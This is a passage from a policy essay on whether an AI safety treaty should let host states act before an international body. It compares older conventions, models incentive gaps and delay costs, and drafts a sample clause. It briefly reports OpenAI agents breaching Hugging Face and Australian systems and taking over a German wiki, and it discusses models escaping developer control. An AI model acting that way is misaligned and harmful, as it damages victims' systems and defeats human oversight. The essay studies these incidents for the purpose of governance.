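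Reporting deadlines would not have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI apparently had no record of the break-in, because they run from discovery. A company that monitors its agents poorly can therefore report very late and still comply. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but the outside researchers did not examine it.

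OpenAI's staff saw warning signs on 27 June and 5 July but resumed the tests, so better monitoring would not have been enough. If OpenAI had been obliged to report any serious failure of containment within 24 hours, American officials could have heard on 28 June, 13 days before the attack on Hugging Face, and asked why the tests were continuing. This deadline, which would have applied to the company, is the only one considered here that might have prevented the attack. However, OpenAI's later review covered billions of agent runs, and if companies had to report every odd result, a regulator with a few dozen staff could miss the serious ones.

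Reports could also come from victims and outside researchers. Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI did. Outside researchers found a third case, in which OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki and posted about 18,000 messages in two months. The Commission later received a report from OpenAI but would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A treaty body that accepted reports from victims and researchers would depend less on the developer. Accepting such reports would not have helped Australia, where nobody seems to have noticed the break-in until OpenAI's email. OpenAI could trace that incident only because it still had records from June, so a duty to report would achieve little without a duty to keep the logs.

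## What the cases share and what they show about sovereignty and safety

The older conventions and the one binding treaty on AI give very different answers to the five questions about a domestic-first clause.

| Convention | What must the state do first? | Who judges whether it is enough? | By when? | What may the international body do meanwhile? | What follows if the state fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
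| Kyoto Protocol | Make domestic action a "significant element" of its effort | A compliance branch that can only advise | No date | Review reports | Advice |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Provide an effective remedy | The Court | No deadline for national courts | Order interim measures | The Court hears the case |
| Rome Statute | Genuinely investigate or prosecute | The ICC's judges | One month to claim a case, with a review after six | Preserve evidence, with the judges' permission | The ICC takes the case |
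| EU treaties (subsidiarity) | Nothing | EU lawmakers, with light review by the Court of Justice | Eight weeks for parliaments to object | Continue with the draft law | The Union can legislate without waiting for a failure |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | License and inspect plants through a separate regulator | The state itself, with comments from other governments | A report at least every three years | Organise peer review | Consultation |
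| Nuclear safeguards agreements | Keep accounts of nuclear material | The IAEA's Board | Regular reports, and urgent access without delay | Inspect | Referral to the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Enforce the ban, declare plants and answer questions | The government that asked, or the OPCW's members after an inspection | Ten days to answer | Inspect at another state's request | Loss of rights, or referral to the Security Council |
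| International Health Regulations | Assess the outbreak and notify WHO | WHO's Director-General, but only on whether there is an emergency | 48 hours to assess, 24 to notify | Seek verification and offer help | A public warning and non-binding advice |
| Council of Europe AI Convention | Adopt "appropriate" measures | A national oversight body | Two years for the first report | Discuss and recommend | Negotiation |

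### Patterns across the conventions

Only the two courts must wait until the state has failed to deal with a case, as a strict domestic-first clause requires. Both have outside judges and can take up the case themselves, but neither has a deadline for doing so. The treaties on disease and chemical weapons set deadlines of hours or days, but have no independent judge of whether the state's response is good enough. None of the nine combines a short deadline for the state, a short deadline for the judge and a penalty that the international body can impose by itself. An AI treaty that did so would combine features that have so far worked only separately.

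The disputes over the Kyoto Protocol's "supplemental" rule and Navalny's poisoning suggest that negotiators need both a list of specific actions the state must take and someone to judge how well it has carried them out.

International bodies also use their routine powers far more often than powers that depend on an accusation. Nuclear inspectors visit every year, while no government has ever requested a challenge inspection for chemical weapons.

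Waiting for national authorities does the least damage when the international body can act in the meantime. The human rights court can let national judges finish because it can stop a deportation until they have ruled. WHO had no comparable power over the outbreak in Wuhan. For an AI treaty, the choice of interim measures may matter more than whether national or international authorities act first.

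An important weakness of these comparisons is that governments chose the rules themselves. They accepted strict checks where they expected to benefit and chose loose ones where compliance would have been expensive or limited their freedom. Strong clauses may therefore work partly because the parties already agreed on the aim, and countries could copy the wording of nuclear safeguards into an AI treaty without agreeing on its aim.

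### The case for letting the host state act first

Voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly, but not an international inspector. A domestic-first clause leaves decisions with an accountable government for as long as that government does its job. This argument is weaker for China, whose people cannot vote their government out, and for any country that relies on company promises its legislature never debated. It also leaves out people abroad, who share the risk but have no vote in the host state.

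National officials know the local law and can compel witnesses, while outsiders need time to learn how a developer works. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. Its understanding of what might slow progress still changed several times during those eleven weeks. An inspector on a two-day visit would have learned much less. But a national regulator has the advantage of local knowledge only if it has hired people who know the company well.

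The most practical argument for the clause is that it could make a treaty easier to ratify. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes a trade-off between breadth and depth, in which a treaty can attract many members or bind them strictly but will struggle to do both. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept legal obligations to a minimum so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left. A domestic-first clause offers a compromise, because a host state that would reject inspectors with immediate access might accept inspectors who come only if domestic oversight fails.

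This argument depends on how the United States and China would respond, which nobody knows. If both would join a stricter treaty, the clause needlessly gives them extra time. If neither would join even with the clause, it makes no difference. The clause is worth including only if it changes at least one government's decision.

Supporters also value the freedom to experiment, which Stauffacher compares to federalism. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in an inadequate institution could be worse than having many separate ones. National experiments are a good response to the dilemma when a country can survive a mistake and others can learn from it, but they are much less attractive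 when one country's failure could harm everyone.

The last argument concerns secrets. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls this irresponsible. Both positions are reasonable, since publishing a company's methods could speed up the race, but without the evidence readers have to take METR's word for its conclusions. An advantage of acting domestically first is that a national regulator could read the full evidence without sending any of it abroad. Foreign governments would then have to trust the regulator, as METR's readers have to trust METR.

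### Whose sovereignty the clause protects

Suppose an American company's model, running in a data centre in a small country, disables hospital booking systems in Kenya. Under a clause that gives the developer's state the first chance to act, the United States gets time to investigate. If the clause also covers the country with the data centre, that country gets the same right but can't use it without an agency that understands AI. Kenya has to wait and gains nothing from the clause. In today's market, a domestic-first clause therefore mainly protects the few states that host frontier developers.

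Weaker states could still benefit later. An international body might find it easier to inspect a small country's first AI developer than to confront the United States or China, and a clause that applied equally to everyone would give the small country as much time to respond as those two get. Stauffacher makes the related argument that rivals can negotiate safety rules if the rules depend on what a model can do and not on who built it.

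States harmed by another country's AI also lose sovereignty, if sovereignty includes control over what happens in their own territory. Stauffacher gives an example from June 2026, when strikes on large data centres in the Gulf caused failures in banking, payments, transport and logistics in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. War caused these failures, not a faulty model, but those countries still lost control of essential services because of decisions made elsewhere. Australia's government was in a similar position in 2026, when it learned from a company that a foreign AI agent had been inside its computers months earlier.

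The host state can therefore appeal to sovereignty to keep outsiders away from its companies, and the harmed state can appeal to it to keep those companies' models out of its systems. To protect one state's freedom, a treaty has to limit the other's, and a domestic-first clause that gives harmed states no rights resolves every early doubt in the host's favour.

Many governments are more immediately concerned about whether they will get access to advanced AI at all. Stauffacher cites a 2024 United Nations count in which 118 countries belonged to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance. He thinks most states will refuse binding rules on extreme risks if the countries that already have the technology seem to be shutting others out. He would pair safety duties with help in adapting open models and with shared regional computing centres. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty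 contained a similar promise to share peaceful technology, and many developing countries think the nuclear powers have not kept it well. A domestic-first clause would not give these governments access, so it would have to be part of a wider bargain to attract them.

### The incentive gap

A host state may have excellent institutions and still gain too little from a safety measure to pay for it. Let H be the harm from an AI catastrophe, s the share of that harm that would fall on the host state, and Δp the amount by which a safety measure would cut the probability of the catastrophe. The measure costs the host state C. A government that counts only its own country's gains and losses will act only if

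s × Δp × H > C

The world as a whole gains Δp × H. If C is between s × Δp × H and Δp × H, the measure is worth its cost to the world but not to the host.

An example with invented figures shows how large the gap can be. Suppose H is $10 trillion, the measure cuts the probability by one percentage point and costs the host $20 billion, and the host would suffer 10% of the harm. The world gains $100 billion, but the host gains only $10 billion, so acting would leave it with a net loss of $10 billion. It would act only if its share of the harm were above 20%.

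A very large host might therefore act without any treaty. If a country with a quarter of the world economy suffered in proportion, it would gain $25 billion for the $20 billion it spent. But the gap can remain even between large hosts, because each benefits from the other's caution. Suppose two hosts would each suffer 15% of the harm, and each can cut the probability by one point for $20 billion. The table gives one host's net gain in billions of dollars.

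| | The other host acts | The other host does not act |
|---|---|---|
| This host acts | +10 | −5 |
| This host does not act | +15 | 0 |

Each host does better by not taking the measure, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both took it. A treaty that commits both to the measure solves this problem if each can check on the other. A long domestic-first period slows checking, so one host could delay the measure at little risk while the other bore the burden of taking it.

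A penalty could close the gap. If q is the probability that an international body catches and penalises a host for failing to act, and F is the cost of the penalty, the host will act when

s × Δp × H + q × F > C

In the first example, q × F has to exceed $10 billion, so if the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty would have to cost the host more than $40 billion. Under a treaty whose only sanction is advice, F is close to zero, and faster procedures do not raise it.

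Payments could also close the gap. The other countries gain $90 billion from the measure, so paying the host any amount between $10 billion and $90 billion would leave every country better off. But few parliaments would approve money for one of the world's richest countries to regulate its own companies. Offering access to markets or to shared safety research would be easier.

The formula assumes that governments agree on the risk, but they don't. If American officials believed that the measure would cut the probability by only 0.1 of a percentage point, they would estimate the worldwide gain at $10 billion and reject a $20 billion measure even if they cared equally about every country. A penalty might make them comply, but it wouldn't persuade them that they were wrong. Better evidence about the risk could help persuade them, and shared testing would be one way to get it.

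### What a delay costs

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take human experts. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. If this length doubles every d months, then over a wait of t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t ÷ d)

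With a doubling time of four months, a 20-month wait spans five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. The table compares some waits under the older conventions, using three estimates of the doubling time.

| Wait | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days (health rules, assessment and notice) | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 1 month (time to claim a case at the ICC) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
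| 14 months (the Philippine deferral) | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| 20 months (the deferral and the appeal) | 47 | 32 | 7 |

The four-month figure comes from METR's original chart, as described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a figure of 3.6 months for the update METR released on 20 November 2026, and credits it to The Information. The seven-month estimate, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), covers the period since 2019, though the paper noted that progress might have sped up since 2024.

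The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which remains untested. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, most results stayed within the earlier margins of error.

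Those margins are wide for the strongest models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR warned that its previous set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

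The tasks also differ from ordinary work because most involve software and have answers that a computer can usually check. Epoch AI, a research institute, found a similar acceleration on other measures but cautions that it may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. Naam goes further and argues from AI companies' internal figures that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He estimates that agents complete research tasks with 80% success when the tasks are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. On METR's chart, the best model had already reached four hours at that success rate early in 2026.

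Naam has good evidence that the benchmark exaggerates what agents can do at work today, but his evidence that progress is slow is less convincing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are the company's own estimates, but they describe a substantial change in seven months, half the length of the Philippine deferral.

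A 32-fold increase in task length doesn't mean 32 times the danger, because safety methods may improve during the wait and some longer tasks are harmless. The main problem with a long delay is that investigators end up judging a model that its developer has already replaced, and a finding that the old model was safe enough would reveal little about the new one. If a model could handle an eight-hour task when an inquiry began, its successor 20 months later could handle one of 256 hours, or more than six working weeks. Even with a seven-month doubling time, the figure would be about 58 hours.

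Waiting may also become riskier over time. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though METR called this figure very uncertain. If the acceleration continues, a 30-day limit that governments accepted when they signed the treaty could become too long.

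Negotiating a treaty can take far longer than any waiting period it contains. Cihon and colleagues point out that governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol for three years and then waited another eight for it to enter into force. Trade negotiators took 8 months to cut tariffs among 19 countries in 1947, but the round that began in 1986, eventually with 125 parties, took 91 months. If a clause that adds a three-week delay in each incident persuaded a main host state to join one year earlier, the clause would probably make the treaty better for safety overall. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Negotiators would then have little time to draft, so they should work out the deadlines beforehand.

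### Remedies and their limits

A minimum national standard would specify what every host state must have in place before an incident, such as a regulator that can enter premises, obtain logs and stop a training run. Stauffacher offers banking as a template. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system, and kept control of the rest of banking regulation. A minimum standard for AI could likewise apply only to the most capable models. It would narrow the incentive gap between rivals, because each would bear similar burdens, but a demanding standard could also deter a main host state from joining. The standard would have to cover the regulator's powers and staff, since nobody can yet specify how safe a model must be.

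Short deadlines work best for simple first steps. Within a day, an authority can order a company to keep its logs, but METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which suggests that a full explanation within two weeks is unrealistic. A treaty that required complete findings too soon would produce shallow ones. The treaty should also set a deadline for the judge and a rule for what happens if the judge misses it.

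An outside judge of adequacy would need to see confidential evidence that other governments could not, so those governments would have to trust it. Cihon and colleagues warn that a central body gives lobbyists a single target, so the judge should have to publish its reasons and should not depend on one government or company for funding. Experts will also be scarce, and AI is not ready to replace them. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, AI models designed evaluations, but METR staff considered none of them useful.

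Mild interim measures give the most safety for the least loss of control. An order to preserve records requires storage space and some staff time from a company. But a suspension can cut off paying customers and any hospitals or banks that rely on the model, so it should require a higher standard of proof, expire automatically and allow a quick appeal.

Help for weaker regulators would make the clause fairer, but it wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that the United States and China can afford inspectors but may lack a reason to send them. Help is more valuable to countries that receive foreign models or host foreign data centres. A common pool of specialists would make it cheaper to provide, because separate institutions would otherwise compete for the same few experts, as Cihon and colleagues note.

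The treaty also needs an exemption for irreversible harm, because the right to act first is useless once a dangerous model has spread. It would be difficult to keep the exemption from replacing the rule, since almost any AI incident could conceivably have irreversible effects and a suspicious government would assume the worst. A short list of triggers would be safer than a general test. The list could include a model running outside its developer's control and the planned publication of a model that has crossed an agreed danger threshold. It will probably omit something important, so the parties would have to update it regularly.

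### A sample clause, drafted by the author

The following text is the author's own draft, not taken from any treaty or proposal. "The Agency" is the treaty's international body, and annexes would define serious incidents, the minimum standard and the danger thresholds.

1. When a serious AI incident occurs, the host state shall within 24 hours name an authority to investigate, order the developer to preserve its records, and inform the Agency and any state it knows to be affected. Time runs from the moment when either the host state or the developer learns of the incident.
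2. Within 14 days of that moment, the host state shall contain the incident and file evidence of its authority's work. A developer's own inquiry counts only if the authority can compel the developer to cooperate.
3. Within a further seven days, five experts from uninvolved countries shall decide whether the host state is investigating genuinely and meets the minimum standard. If they miss this deadline, the Agency may act under paragraph 5.
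4. At any time, one of the experts may order the host state to preserve evidence or, if there is a risk of irreversible harm, to suspend a model or training run for up to 14 days. The host state may appeal to all five, who shall answer within 72 hours.
5. If the experts find the national action inadequate, the Agency may inspect the developer at 24 hours' notice and order corrective steps. If the host state refuses, any party may bar the developer's models from its market.
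6. An affected state may investigate at the same time, and the host state shall share the evidence it needs. Any state may ask the Agency for help, and the experts shall not treat the request as a sign of failure.
7. The Agency may inspect at once, without waiting for the host state, if a model is running outside its developer's control or if a developer plans to publish a model above a danger threshold.

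Under the ordinary procedure, inspectors could arrive 22 days after anyone in the company or government learned of the incident. If task lengths double every four months, they would grow by about 13% in that time. Each part of the clause burdens the host state in a different way.

| Paragraph | What the host state gives up | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice and records | Control over when others hear the news | Small |
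| 2. Evidence of action | The freedom to investigate slowly or leave the work to the company | Moderate |
| 3. Outside experts | The final word on whether it has done enough | Large |
| 4. Interim orders | Control over a model or training run for up to two weeks | Small for records, large for a suspension |
| 5. Inspection and market bans | The right to keep foreign inspectors out without paying for it | Very large |
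| 6. Affected states and help | Exclusive control of the evidence | Moderate |
| 7. Immediate action | The first chance to act in the most dangerous cases | Very large |

The first paragraph requires little of governments but a lot of companies. Because the 24 hours can start before officials know about an incident, a host state would need a national law requiring developers to report almost immediately. A government that objects to international regulation in general, as the Trump administration does, might still accept this paragraph, since the incident channel with China is already based on a similar idea.

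Paragraphs 3 and 5 are the most likely to stop a main host state from ratifying. Removing them would leave little more than a reporting system, which would not address the incentive gap. Negotiators could make them easier to accept by applying them only to the few most capable models and by bringing them into force for the United States and China on the same day, so that neither would have to open its developers to inspection first.

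The market ban in paragraph 5 has the same weaknesses as the import bans in the certification plan. The clause provides no remedy if a host state is willing to lose foreign customers and keep a dangerous model running at home.
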